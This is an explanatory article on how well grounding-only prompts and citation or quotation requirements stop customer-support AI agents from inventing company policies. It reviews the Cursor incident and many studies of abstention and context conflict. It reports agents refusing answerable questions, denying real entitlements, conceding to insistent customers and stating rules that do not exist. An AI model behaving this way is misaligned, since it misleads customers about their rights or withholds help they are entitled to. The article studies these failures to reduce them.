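# How well grounding-only prompts and citation requirements prevent invented policies

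## What do these instructions say, and what counts as an invented policy?

Many companies now use language models to answer customers, and these models can state company policies that do not exist. In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, told a user who kept getting logged out when he switched devices that this was expected under a new policy. The bot wrote in an email quoted by eWeek that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) that no such policy existed. Customers cancelled, and cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

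To prevent such answers, companies commonly instruct the model in its prompt to answer only from the documents supplied, cite a source for each claim, and quote the policy's own words. Goldman does not record whether Cursor's bot had any of these instructions or what documents it worked from, so it is unclear from the incident whether the instructions would have prevented it.

### How a support agent arrives at an answer

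A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes an answer by adding one likely piece of text after another. Its general knowledge is what it learned in training. Research papers call this parametric knowledge because training stores it in numbers called parameters. This knowledge covers a great deal about how shops, airlines and insurers usually treat their customers, but it is a poor guide to one firm's current rules, which may never have appeared in the training text or may have changed since.

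A support agent is a language model that answers a company's customers, sometimes with tools for acting on their accounts. Its input normally begins with a system prompt, in which the company sets out the agent's role, tone and rules, and sometimes includes reference material. Customers do not usually see this prompt. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, contains sample prompt text for a fictional insurer. The sample gives the agent a name and role, describes the insurer's products, and includes five example dialogues and a short list of things the agent must and must not do.

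A small firm can paste all its policies into the prompt. For a large firm, this becomes slow and expensive, and the text may not fit. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for relevant short passages, which engineers often call chunks, and adds them to the model's input. Cui and Stuart (2025), in *Writing best practices to optimize RAG applications*, present RAG as the remedy for a basic limit of language models, that they otherwise have only their training data to work from.

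Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a ready-made system of this kind. AWS's *The leverage of LLM system prompt by Knowledge Bases for Bedrock* uses logs from May 2024 to trace how the system handled one question, "what is django?" (Django is a framework for building websites). The software first converted the question into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then searched a database that already held embeddings of every passage in Django's documentation and retrieved the five closest matches. It put those passages into the system prompt with instructions on how to use them, and sent everything to the model.

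AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation* also gives a default maximum of five passages, although a developer can raise it. An instruction to use only "the documents" therefore usually limits the model to a few passages that the search picked for their resemblance to the question. If the search misses a rule, the model doesn't receive it.

### The wording of the three instructions

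A grounding-only prompt tells the model to answer only from the supplied documents and to say so when they do not contain the answer. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* presents these as two separate techniques. The first is to tell Claude to "only use information from provided documents and not its general knowledge". The second is to give it explicit permission to admit uncertainty, and the suggested wording is "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." Declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient is called abstention.

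AWS's *Build your own RAG*, written for Amazon's Nova models, combines the two. It tells the model to answer "using only information from the search results", then repeats, "DO NOT USE INFORMATION THAT IS NOT IN SEARCH RESULTS!" If the results do not contain the answer, the model should state that it could not find an exact one. If the results are completely irrelevant, the model should say that it found no exact answer and then summarise them anyway. This last instruction suits a search engine better than a support desk, because a customer who asks about one thing and receives a summary of rules on another could easily take those rules for the answer.

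A citation requirement is an instruction to cite the document or passage that supports each claim. AWS asks for numbered markers that identify the supporting passage, so that a reader can check whether the answer is faithful to it. Anthropic also recommends a version in which Claude writes a draft first, then looks for "a direct quote from the documents that supports" each claim and deletes any claim for which it finds none. When the model instead adds markers as it writes, an unsupported claim stays in the answer unless somebody checks its marker.

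A citation can point to a whole document, a block of text or a single line. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, recommends citing blocks of roughly a paragraph each, because whole-document citations are imprecise and line numbers are harder for models to get right. It also provides prohibitions that a citation requirement seems to need in practice, including "Never invent new block IDs" and "Never cite outside knowledge or outside authorities".

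The third instruction, the quotation requirement, requires the model to quote the relevant policy wording exactly. Anthropic recommends it for documents longer than 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Claude first extracts word-for-word quotes, or reports that it found none, and then follows the instruction "Only base your analysis on the extracted quotes." AWS's *New RAG template (with guardrails)* similarly requires the model to "first find exact quotes in the context relevant to the user's question", copy them out word for word, and only then answer.

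In the AWS template, the model writes the quotes in a working area that the software hides from the user. In Anthropic's, the model uses them for the analysis that follows. Neither template asks the model to show customers the quotes, so a firm that wants customers to read the clause itself has to add that instruction. The built-in prompt in the AWS logs of May 2024 told the model to use only the search results and cite them, but forbade it to quote them directly in its answer.

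A company that has "turned on grounding" may be using one, two or all three of the instructions, and a small edit to the prompt can remove one. In AWS's *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting*, a developer rewrites the default prompt to get answers in German but leaves out a placeholder for formatting instructions, and the answers then arrive without citations.

### What the vendors promise

Anthropic says that giving a model permission to say "I don't know" "can drastically reduce false information", and that direct quotes reduce hallucinations (output that is false or conflicts with the supplied text) by tying the response to the actual text. Anthropic closed the October 2025 version of the guide by cautioning that "while these techniques significantly reduce hallucinations, they don't eliminate them entirely", and told developers to validate critical information in any case.

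AWS is less consistent. In its general guidelines, it suggests only that refining a prompt or adding RAG can reduce hallucinations. But of the Nova template, which combines the documents-only line with the citation markers, AWS writes: "This template will only generate based on retrieved chunks." Taken literally, that is more than an instruction can guarantee, because the instruction is just more text in the model's input and the model can still draw on its general knowledge.

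In the Django log, Claude 3 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, was told to use only the search results and to cite them. It answered that Django had become "a popular and widely-used web framework" and cited the third passage. That passage describes how a newspaper's web team came to write and release Django, but doesn't mention its popularity. The closest support in the other four passages is a remark about a growing list of sites that use it. The statement is true and did no harm, but an agent that adds an equally plausible detail to an answer about refunds may promise a customer a right that the company never granted. One reply from an old model doesn't show how often this happens, and the vendors give no error rates for the wordings they recommend.

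### Invented policies, supported answers and correct answers

An invented policy is a rule, entitlement or restriction that a support agent states to a customer when the company's rules either do not contain it or do not apply it to that customer's case. Cursor's device limit is a simple example, since the rule appeared nowhere in the company's policies. A wrong telephone number or a garbled product description is also an error, but it is not an invented policy because it does not tell customers what they may or may not do.

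The second half of the definition covers misapplication, where the agent retrieves the correct rule but applies it wrongly to a customer's case. Suppose a hotel lets members of its loyalty scheme cancel without charge, and its agent tells a guest who is not a member that he can do the same. The rule exists, and the agent may even have quoted it accurately. Calling this a mistake of reasoning and reserving "invented" for rules made up from nothing is useful to an engineer looking for the fault, but it makes no difference to the guest, who may act on an entitlement he does not have. A member who is wrongly told that she must pay is also misled, and she is perhaps less likely to find out, since a customer who accepts a refusal has little reason to test it.

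Customers have few ways to tell a false rule from a real one when both come through the company's own support channel, and the company may be held responsible for the false one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how a tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a retroactive bereavement discount that its chatbot had described.

An answer is supported if its claims follow from the supplied text, and correct if it agrees with the company's actual rules. When the text is incomplete or out of date, a supported answer can be wrong, as when an agent accurately reports last year's cancellation fee. An unsupported answer can also be correct, as when a model guesses a customary rule from general knowledge and the company happens to have that rule.

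Much of the vendors' advice on testing concerns whether the agent's input supports its answers. Anthropic recommends that developers judge the correctness of company and product information against what Claude received in its input, and aim for 100 percent. An agent could reach that target and still mislead customers if the input was wrong. This could easily happen with Anthropic's own sample prompt, where one example dialogue lists "cybersecurity protection" and flatbed towing among the benefits of electric car insurance, but the product information in the same prompt mentions neither. An agent that repeated these benefits would have support for its answer, because the dialogue is part of its input. But whether a policyholder with a hacked car could claim would depend on the insurance contract, which the agent has not received.

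All three instructions concern how the answer relates to the supplied text. If the model follows them perfectly, the text will support the answer. Whether the answer is correct then depends on the text itself and on how the agent applies it.

### Six causes

An agent can come to state an invented policy in at least six ways, and a single wrong answer may involve more than one.

1. No document covers the customer's question, and the agent supplies a plausible rule where it should have abstained.
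2. A document does cover the question, but the model's general knowledge displaces it. The agent states what companies of that sort usually do.
3. The retrieved text is incomplete, outdated or contradictory, so that even a faithful report of it can be wrong.
4. The agent has the right rule and misapplies it to the facts of the customer's case.
5. The agent gives way to the customer's claim or demand although the evidence is against it, which is called a sycophantic concession.
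6. The agent favours the company, for instance by denying a customer something to which the rules entitle her.

The vendors have written separate instructions for several of these. For contradictory text, OpenAI tells the model to cite the conflicting passages and describe the conflict. For insistent customers, AWS warns the model in its May 2024 prompt that a user's assertion is not necessarily true. Anthropic forbids its insurance agent to make promises "it's not authorized to make". For applying rules, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests that a support agent decide eligibility from the available policy and account data, and ask for the smallest missing item when evidence is lacking. The guide also warns against false denials: "Absence of evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no.'" Such a denial can come from a gap in the documents as easily as from a bias towards the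 company.

These extra lines are evidence of what the vendors worry about, and they suggest that the vendors do not expect a documents-only instruction to deal with every cause on its own. They do not show how common each cause is or whether the extra lines work.

### The example shop

A fictional online shop, the same one in every worked example from here on, has two written rules on returns:

- Rule 4.1: An unopened item may be returned within 30 days of delivery for a refund to the card used.
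- Rule 4.2: Items bought in a sale may only be exchanged.

The shop has no written rule on price matching, the practice of lowering a price to meet a competitor's.

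## How does telling a model to use only the documents change its answer?

Suppose a customer asks the example shop, "How many days do I have to claim a price match?" The shop has no written rule on price matching, so the search retrieves the closest text, which is the two rules on returns. The model then writes an answer from the question, those two rules and the company's instructions.

For each next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities that take this token into account. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole answer:

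P(answer | question, passages, instruction) = P(token 1 | question, passages, instruction) × P(token 2 | token 1, question, passages, instruction) × …

The vertical bar means "given". *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the process the same way but does not list the instruction separately. A grounding-only prompt is to the right of the bar, along with the question and the passages, so it can change how likely each token is. It does not remove any token from the vocabulary or check the finished answer against the documents.

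A purely extractive system can only return text copied from the documents. It could never write that the shop matches prices for 14 days, because no document contains those words. At worst, it would answer the price-matching question with an irrelevant sentence, such as the 30-day rule on returns, which could still mislead the customer.

### Where a 14-day rule would come from

Without a grounding-only prompt, the model is likely to produce a number. The customer asks as if the shop matches prices, and in ordinary text a question of that form usually gets a direct answer, so the reply is likely to begin "You can request a price match within". Nearly every sensible continuation of those words is a length of time, and the model draws the usual ones from its general knowledge of retailers, perhaps 7, 14 or 30 days. If the software picks "14 days", the agent has stated a rule that the shop does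 not have, even though each token was a reasonable continuation of the text before it.

A grounding-only prompt affects the answer mainly by changing how it begins. It makes "I can't find a price-matching rule in our policies" more likely, and few answers that begin this way go on to name a number of days. Suppose, for illustration, that without the instruction the model accepts the customer's premise 80 percent of the time and then writes "14 days" in half of those answers. It would state the 14-day rule in 40 percent of its answers. If the instruction cuts acceptance of the premise to 5 percent, and the model still writes "14 days" in half of those cases, the rule appears in 2.5 percent of answers. The instruction could also change which number the model gives. The only period in the passages is 30 days, so a model that relies on them may offer a 30-day price match, which is equally invented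 but looks better supported.

Hu and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account when they traced each fragment of answers by two Llama models back to the earlier text that had contributed most to it. Unsupported fragments depended more on what the model had already written, and less on the supplied passages, than supported fragments did. In the shop's case, "14 days" would come more from the words "price match within" than from either returns rule.

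Another way to see where a sentence came from is to remove the passages and check whether the sentence becomes less likely. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, calculates this for each sentence:

gap = average over its tokens of [log P(token | earlier text, passages) − log P(token | earlier text, no passages)]

A sentence that rests on a passage tends to have a large gap, while one that comes mostly from general knowledge has a gap near zero. Bouke tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators have marked the unsupported parts. When one supported and one unsupported sentence were chosen at random, the unsupported one had the smaller gap 72 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the scoring model, compared with 50 percent by chance. The method worked least well on short factual questions that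 the scoring model could answer from memory. The shop's real returns rule could cause the same difficulty, because thirty days is such a common period that a correct answer based on rule 4.1 might be almost as likely without the rule.

### Whether to answer at all

The instruction has to affect both whether the model answers when the passages contain no answer, as with price matching, and which answer it gives when the passages conflict with its general knowledge. The shop's rule 4.2 could create such a conflict, since a model may have learned that shops commonly refund unopened goods, including sale items.

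*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats these as different problems. In its example of the first, the passage says only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the model is asked whether he founded Microsoft. A model restricted to the passage should say that it does not know, but GPT-3.5 said yes.

More recent models respond strongly to the instruction, at least when the gap in the evidence is obvious. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 125 questions about public facts. He scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. The models averaged 0.299 when they were given no facts and told to answer to the best of their knowledge. The average fell to 0.035 when the prompt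 told them to use only the provided facts and then stated that none were available. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, but their answers contained very little of it under the restrictive prompt.

This score does not distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that confidently gives a wrong answer, since both score close to zero. Canedo interprets the low scores as models declining, which is plausible, but the score alone cannot rule out some invention. The test was easier than customer support in one respect, because the models were told that the facts were missing. In another condition, Canedo supplied facts from an unrelated question, and the average score under the restrictive prompt was 0.005. A search of a shop's policies is more likely to return something close to the subject, such as a refund rule for a question about refunding a price difference.

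### When the documents contradict general knowledge

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model would follow a passage over its memory by replacing the correct name in the passage with a different one. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory. They counted how often it still gave the memorised name, as a share of all answers that contained either name. For text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, the share was 35.2 percent with a plain prompt and 16.6 percent when "based on the given text" was added to the question. The lowest share, 3.0 percent, came from a prompt without that phrase. It presented the passage as a narrator's statement, asked for the answer in the narrator's opinion, and included a written instruction and worked examples containing false facts.

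By 2026, a plain instruction could be enough to make a model follow a document that contradicted what it had learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. When the prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document" and ruled out prior knowledge, all five followed the document essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, they followed the document in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

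That swing is the difference between two opposite instructions, so it overstates what a grounding-only prompt adds to a prompt with no instruction about sources. In a larger run without such an instruction, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the false sentence about 98 or 99 percent of the time. Llama was the main exception, following it for only 72 percent of the best-known facts. Most of these models therefore followed a clear document with or without the instruction.

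Models followed the document less often once they had already given an answer. Jeripity Venkata first let each model answer from memory, then showed it the contradicting sentence in the next turn, again with no instruction to prefer the document. Claude followed the sentence in 85 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84 percent, and both fell to about 71 percent for the best-known facts. In a long support chat, an agent that guessed a rule early on may therefore keep to its guess when a later search finds the real one. The experiment does not show whether a grounding-only prompt would correct this.

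In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze told six models to answer multiple-choice questions strictly from a passage, without external knowledge. All six still did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned in training than when it agreed. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, at about 31 points.

The design of the two experiments probably explains much of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues listed the model's own belief among the answer options, which kept it in the prompt. The passages behind the 31-point gap were also deliberately implausible. One attributes the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. Few returns policies are that strange, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent would ignore an ordinary company rule. It is better evidence that a model told to use only the documents can still use general knowledge, which is a greater concern for a company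 with very unusual terms.

Stronger wording did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues tested two small models with a neutral instruction and with one that began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over all their tasks, the stronger instruction raised Mistral-7B's score from 46.5 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. Changing the task helped more. When models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question, conflicts between the documents and what the models had learned in training made little difference.

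### What the model registers internally

A model might invent a rule because it doesn't detect that the passages lack one, or because it detects this and answers anyway. To tell these two causes apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer calculates as the model processes text.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for what inside a model determines whether it answers from a passage or from memory. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, with an instruction either to listen only to the context or to ignore it. They argue that to do this task, a model must recall one answer from memory, read another from the passage and choose between them. In models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, they found that a single dimension in one layer encoded the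 choice, and changing its value could switch the answer from London to Paris or back. The two instructions produced clearly different values in models that did the task well, but values that were hard to tell apart in models that did it badly, so an instruction can fail because it barely changes this value.

A model's activations can also indicate that a passage lacks the answer to a question. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, averaged a model's activations over questions that a passage could not answer and subtracted the average for questions that it could, which gave a direction in activation space. They then classified new questions by how far their activations lay along this direction. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, this test had F1 scores between 75.9 and 96.4 percent, a measure that penalizes both missed cases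 and false alarms. When the researchers added enough of this direction to the activations, the models abstained in 96 percent of cases. When they removed it, the models tended to answer even without sufficient evidence.

A model can answer even when its activations indicate that the documents are insufficient. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations of 16 open models whether the supplied documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. It was right up to 91 percent of the time. When the models were prompted to answer, refuse or report a conflict, most scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Smaller models tended to answer everything, while larger ones often refused questions that the documents answered.

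Some of that gap may come from the test, which cut off most replies at 64 tokens and identified refusals by set phrases. There was no gap for gpt-oss-20b, the only model that Huq and colleagues ran with written reasoning and a longer limit. Its best prompt and the classifier both reached 82 percent. For the other models, the results suggest that an agent's invented answer is weak evidence that it failed to detect that the rule was missing.

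A more drastic approach is to train a model to have little general knowledge to draw on. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymised text. Without documents, one with 3 billion parameters answered 3.8 percent of questions correctly on a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3 percent for its ordinary counterpart. It is unclear whether such training would also remove general assumptions, such as that a price-match period lasts 14 days.

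### Why company rules are a hard case

Most of these experiments use public facts, which models often remember correctly, but a model can't rely on memory for a company's private rules. In Canedo's test with unrelated facts, models allowed to use their own knowledge scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. Questions about a shop's private terms belong in the second group. The model can still make a plausible guess from common industry practice, and that guess will sound normal to the customer and to an employee skimming the transcripts.

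The question itself can add to the pressure. "How many days do I have?" has a direct answer only if a rule exists, so a model that finds none has to say so instead of answering the question as asked. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the internal directions for missing evidence, false premises and unsolvable problems shared a component in three model families. Adding that component made the models abstain in 78 to 100 percent of cases.

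But pushing a model towards abstention can produce false denials. Under this intervention, Lim and colleagues asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, and one model replied that there was no such person, although the answer is Cleopatra. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it said "We don't match prices", which the documents support no better than the 14-day rule. An agent that keeps to the documents can say only that it found no rule on price matching, and perhaps offer to ask a member of staff.

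In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) came closest to testing this situation. They built question sets from Singapore government information on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, and removed the entry that answered each question. They then gave a 2024 version of GPT-4o the five most similar remaining entries and strictly instructed it to rely on them alone. The model abstained about 61 percent of the time. Only a third of the answers it did give were even partly correct.

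## How many unsupported answers does the instruction prevent, and what does it cost?

The 61 percent abstention rate in the Singapore test was measured with the instruction in place, so it doesn't show how many unsupported answers the instruction prevented. To measure that, an experimenter has to put the same questions to the same model with and without the instruction. A model that declined every question would never invent a rule, but it would be useless. The test therefore also needs questions that the documents do answer, to measure how often the instruction makes the model decline those.

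Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, ran a small test that meets both conditions. It had 50 questions in five groups of ten:

- Answerable: the supplied text contains the answer.
- Unanswerable: the text is empty or does not contain the answer.
- Conflicting: two sources give contradictory answers.
- Degraded retrieval: the text is on the right subject but lacks the answer.
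- Adversarial pressure: there is no answer to find, and the user demands a confident one.

Hintsanen tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten were answerable, and the models should have abstained on the other 40. Each model was tried in four set-ups: an ordinary prompt, a prompt that told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, the ordinary prompt followed by a separate software check, and the abstention prompt followed by the same check. The table gives unsupported or wrong answers as a share of all 50 questions.

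| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction to abstain | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Software check | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction and check | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The instruction alone eliminated unsupported answers from both GPT-4o models and reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's from 25 to 3. It also seemed to cause few needless refusals, as each GPT-4o model declined one of the ten questions it should have answered.

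More than half of the unsupported answers that the instruction prevented in GPT-4o-mini were to questions with conflicting sources. With the ordinary prompt, the model picked a side in all ten of these questions, which accounts for ten of its 19 unsupported answers. The degraded-retrieval questions are more like the example shop's price-matching question, and they test the kind of gap that matters most here. GPT-4o-mini answered only three of those ten with the ordinary prompt and none with the instruction, so its results provide little evidence about that kind of gap.

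Zero answers to 40 unanswerable questions is also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. If a model answered a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no answers in 40 attempts would be (1 − p)^40, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 0.072. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 questions a year on matters its documents don't cover could send out about 700 invented answers. The 10 percent over-abstention rate is even less certain, because one question out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

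All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Hintsanen wrote the questions by hand, each with one clear defect, and used only one wording of the instruction. That wording was about insufficient evidence in general, which is not quite the same as telling a model to answer only from certain documents.

A second test suggests that the instruction's effect depends heavily on the model. Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that invites common misconceptions, and supplied no documents, so any answer counted as unsupported, even a true one. The models answered every question with the ordinary prompt. With the instruction, both GPT-4o models abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. It had abstained on 38 of 40 in the earlier test, so that high rate did not carry over to new questions. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper model should test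 the prompt again.

### A check outside the model

The software check in Hintsanen's test can block an answer after the model has written it, which no instruction can do. It calculates a support deficit, S, from three measurements that each run from 0 to 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is agreement, the share of answers that match the majority when the software asks the question three times. P is stability, the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased version. C is coverage, the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. If S is above 0.55, the software replaces the answer with an abstention.

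Suppose the example shop's agent is asked about price matching three times and answers 14 days, 30 days and 7 days. A is then 0.33. With illustrative values of 0.5 for P and 0.3 for C, S is 0.62 and the software blocks the answer. If the agent instead answers 30 days every time, because it took the number from the returns rule, A is 1. P and C might then be 0.8 and 0.5, which lowers S to 0.23, and the invented rule reaches the customer.

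The check failed in a similar way on conflicting evidence, where it let through unsupported answers to 70 percent of the questions for both GPT-4o models. The models chose one source and kept to it. On these answers, Hintsanen found agreement of at least 0.67, stability of at least 0.46 and coverage of at least 0.26. Even those minimum values give an S of 0.54, just under the limit for blocking an answer. The check measures only whether an answer is consistent and uses the document's words, so an answer that faithfully repeats one side of a contradiction can pass.

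Unlike the instruction, the check blocked none of the answerable questions. It also stopped 98 to 100 percent of the answers in the test without documents, including those of GPT-3.5-turbo. Part of that success may be an artefact of how the software measured P, which was by counting shared words. Without documents C is zero, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. Two full sentences can agree in substance but share few words, so the check may have blocked some answers for their phrasing.

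Using the instruction and the check together prevented one more wrong answer in 50 from GPT-3.5-turbo and made no difference for the GPT-4o models. Hintsanen estimates that the combination takes about 22 model calls per question, which is a lot for so small a gain. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with both measures than with the instruction alone, answering two of the 100 questions without documents when it had previously declined them all. The combination blocks any answer that either measure would block, so it can't do worse on the same answers. The model probably wrote different answers on the new run, so a perfect score in one run may not be repeated in the next.

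### Larger and newer tests

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how much the abstention rule in a grounding-only prompt adds to the documents-only restriction. The three small open models tested, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, received one prompt to answer using only the supplied passages and another that added a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

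With the restriction alone, the Llama and Qwen models answered fewer than 4 percent of the questions whose passages were on the subject but lacked the answer. Phi-4-mini answered 26.7 percent on one of the two datasets, but the added rule cut this to 1 percent. The reply format may partly explain the low rates before the rule was added, because it made every model choose between "answer" and "abstain" even when the prompt did not mention abstaining.

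The models did far worse when Setiawan replaced the correct name in a passage with a plausible wrong one. They answered 58.2 percent of these questions under the restriction and 41.6 percent with the added rule, and 63 percent of the answers they still gave repeated the wrong name. Because such a passage contains enough information to answer the question, an instruction about missing information gives the model no reason to decline, so it offers little protection against a document that is wrong.

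Large models in commercial products can also fail to follow the instruction. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into three commercial RAG products and asked 1,000 short factual questions three times each. For 18 questions, the document did not contain the answer, so each product should have declined in all 54 of those trials. OpenAI's and Google's products received the same instruction to rely on the documents and to decline if they did not contain the answer. OpenAI's, running GPT-5.4, still answered in 22.2 percent of those trials, and Google's, running a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered in 98.1 percent.

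The questions concerned public facts, so 33 of Google's 53 unsupported answers and six of OpenAI's 12 were still true. Models would guess a company's private rules correctly far less often. The test was not run without the instruction, so it shows that the instruction can fail but not how much it helped. The test also comes from employees of CustomGPT.ai, the third vendor. Their product answered in 16.7 percent of trials, although it never received the instruction to decline because of an oversight. With only 18 questions, the gap between their product and OpenAI's is not statistically significant, but Google's result is too extreme to attribute to chance.

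An ordinary leaderboard would not have shown most of this. All three products were right 97 to 98 percent of the time when they answered, and Google's answered the largest share of all questions correctly. OpenAI's ranked first instead when Do Rosario and colleagues deducted four points for each wrong answer and each answer the documents could not support.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on a gap much like the shop's. It used the Minecraft wiki as it stood in March 2025 and 300 questions about things that appeared later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. For that question, the search returned pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Given such pages, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer 56.4 percent of the time on average, with a range from 13.0 to 87.7 percent. GPT-5 mini did so 70.3 percent of the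 time and Gemini 3 Flash 71.3 percent. Neither larger nor newer models did reliably better. The prompt allowed general knowledge as well as the retrieved pages, so these figures describe agents without a grounding-only prompt. The comparison included only lighter models from OpenAI and Google, and none from Anthropic.

Thakur and colleagues did not count every refusal as a success. One version of Qwen3 replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide no points. Such denials made up 13.8 percent of the replies to unanswerable questions. A test that counts any refusal as correct would also wrongly credit the shop's agent for saying "We don't match prices".

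Retrieval itself made a large difference. Without any retrieved pages, the models acknowledged the gap only 17.1 percent of the time. An older paper, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent when it received passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the newer result, because the older rates include questions that the passages answered, where abstaining less is an improvement. The paper also found that when the passages were insufficient, the models of that time often answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

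Search results can matter as much as the prompt's wording. When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more searches, correct abstention fell from 56.4 to 46.4 percent, and accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. One model that had correctly abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, found a page on Magma Cubes in a later search and answered from that. Removing the player's story from the question raised correct abstention in all ten models tested. Customers also include stories in their questions, and familiar details in them can lead the search to return familiar but irrelevant rules.

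A search that visibly fails may prevent more unsupported answers than one that always finds something similar. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this on three datasets, with 400 questions in each whose supporting passages were missing. A model that searched by exact terms and logical conditions refused 82.8 percent of the questions on average, compared with 76.7 percent for a model whose search also matched by meaning. The rate of wrong answers was 8.3 percent with the exact search and 12.8 percent with the other. The paper's explanation is that repeated failures of an exact search make it clear that the evidence is missing.

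The best figures come from customer support. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) replayed past support conversations along with some artificial cases. Simpler RAG set-ups made an unsupported claim in 4.8 to 6.2 percent of their answers, and the full agent did so in fewer than 0.1 percent. The paper attributes this to constraints that favour retrieved articles and suppress general knowledge. The result is encouraging for grounding-only prompts, but the constraints may not explain the whole difference, because the full agent also had capabilities that the simpler set-ups lacked. The test also measured whether answers were supported, not whether they were correct.

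Error rates like these depend heavily on whether they are measured per answer or per claim. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a system that used GPT-4 to answer questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, made at least one unsupported claim in 30.8 percent of its answers, but only 2.9 percent of its individual claims were unsupported. If errors fall independently, about a dozen claims per answer would account for the difference. An agent that writes short answers will therefore look safer per answer than one that writes long ones, and it probably is safer for the customer.

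### Questions the agent should have answered

The added rule in Setiawan's test lowered the models' answer rate from 91.7 to 79.3 percent on questions whose passages contained the answer. Setiawan found that 54.2 percent of the 378 answers the rule turned into abstentions had been wrong. For every hundred supported questions, then, the rule removed about seven wrong answers and about six right ones. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the evidence was sufficient made them more cautious, but mostly where caution wasn't needed. Answers to misleading passages fell only from 41.6 to 37.8 percent, while needless abstentions rose from 8.7 to 11.5 percent on questions where some passages were irrelevant but the answer was still there.

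Some models refuse far more answerable questions. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer and added defects to the question or its passages, such as a contradiction, a false premise or a missing fact. GPT-4o answered only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60 percent of those it should have answered. In Hintsanen's test, the same model refused one answerable question in ten.

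Two features of RefusalBench probably explain much of the difference. Its answerable questions contained slight flaws that a competent reader could resolve, and its prompt gave the model a list of specific refusal codes. Real customers leave out order dates and misname products, so their questions may resemble these flawed ones more than Hintsanen's clean ones. A prompt with a long list of reasons to decline could then lead the model to refuse many customers whom the documents would have helped.

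The headline scores in RefusalBench understate how often models avoid inventing an answer. Among more than 30 models, the best refused correctly in 73.0 percent of cases with a single document and 47.4 percent with several, but a refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of defect. A support agent that says it can't find a rule has avoided inventing one, even if it names the wrong defect. Missing information, the defect most like an absent policy, was also among the easiest for models to recognise.

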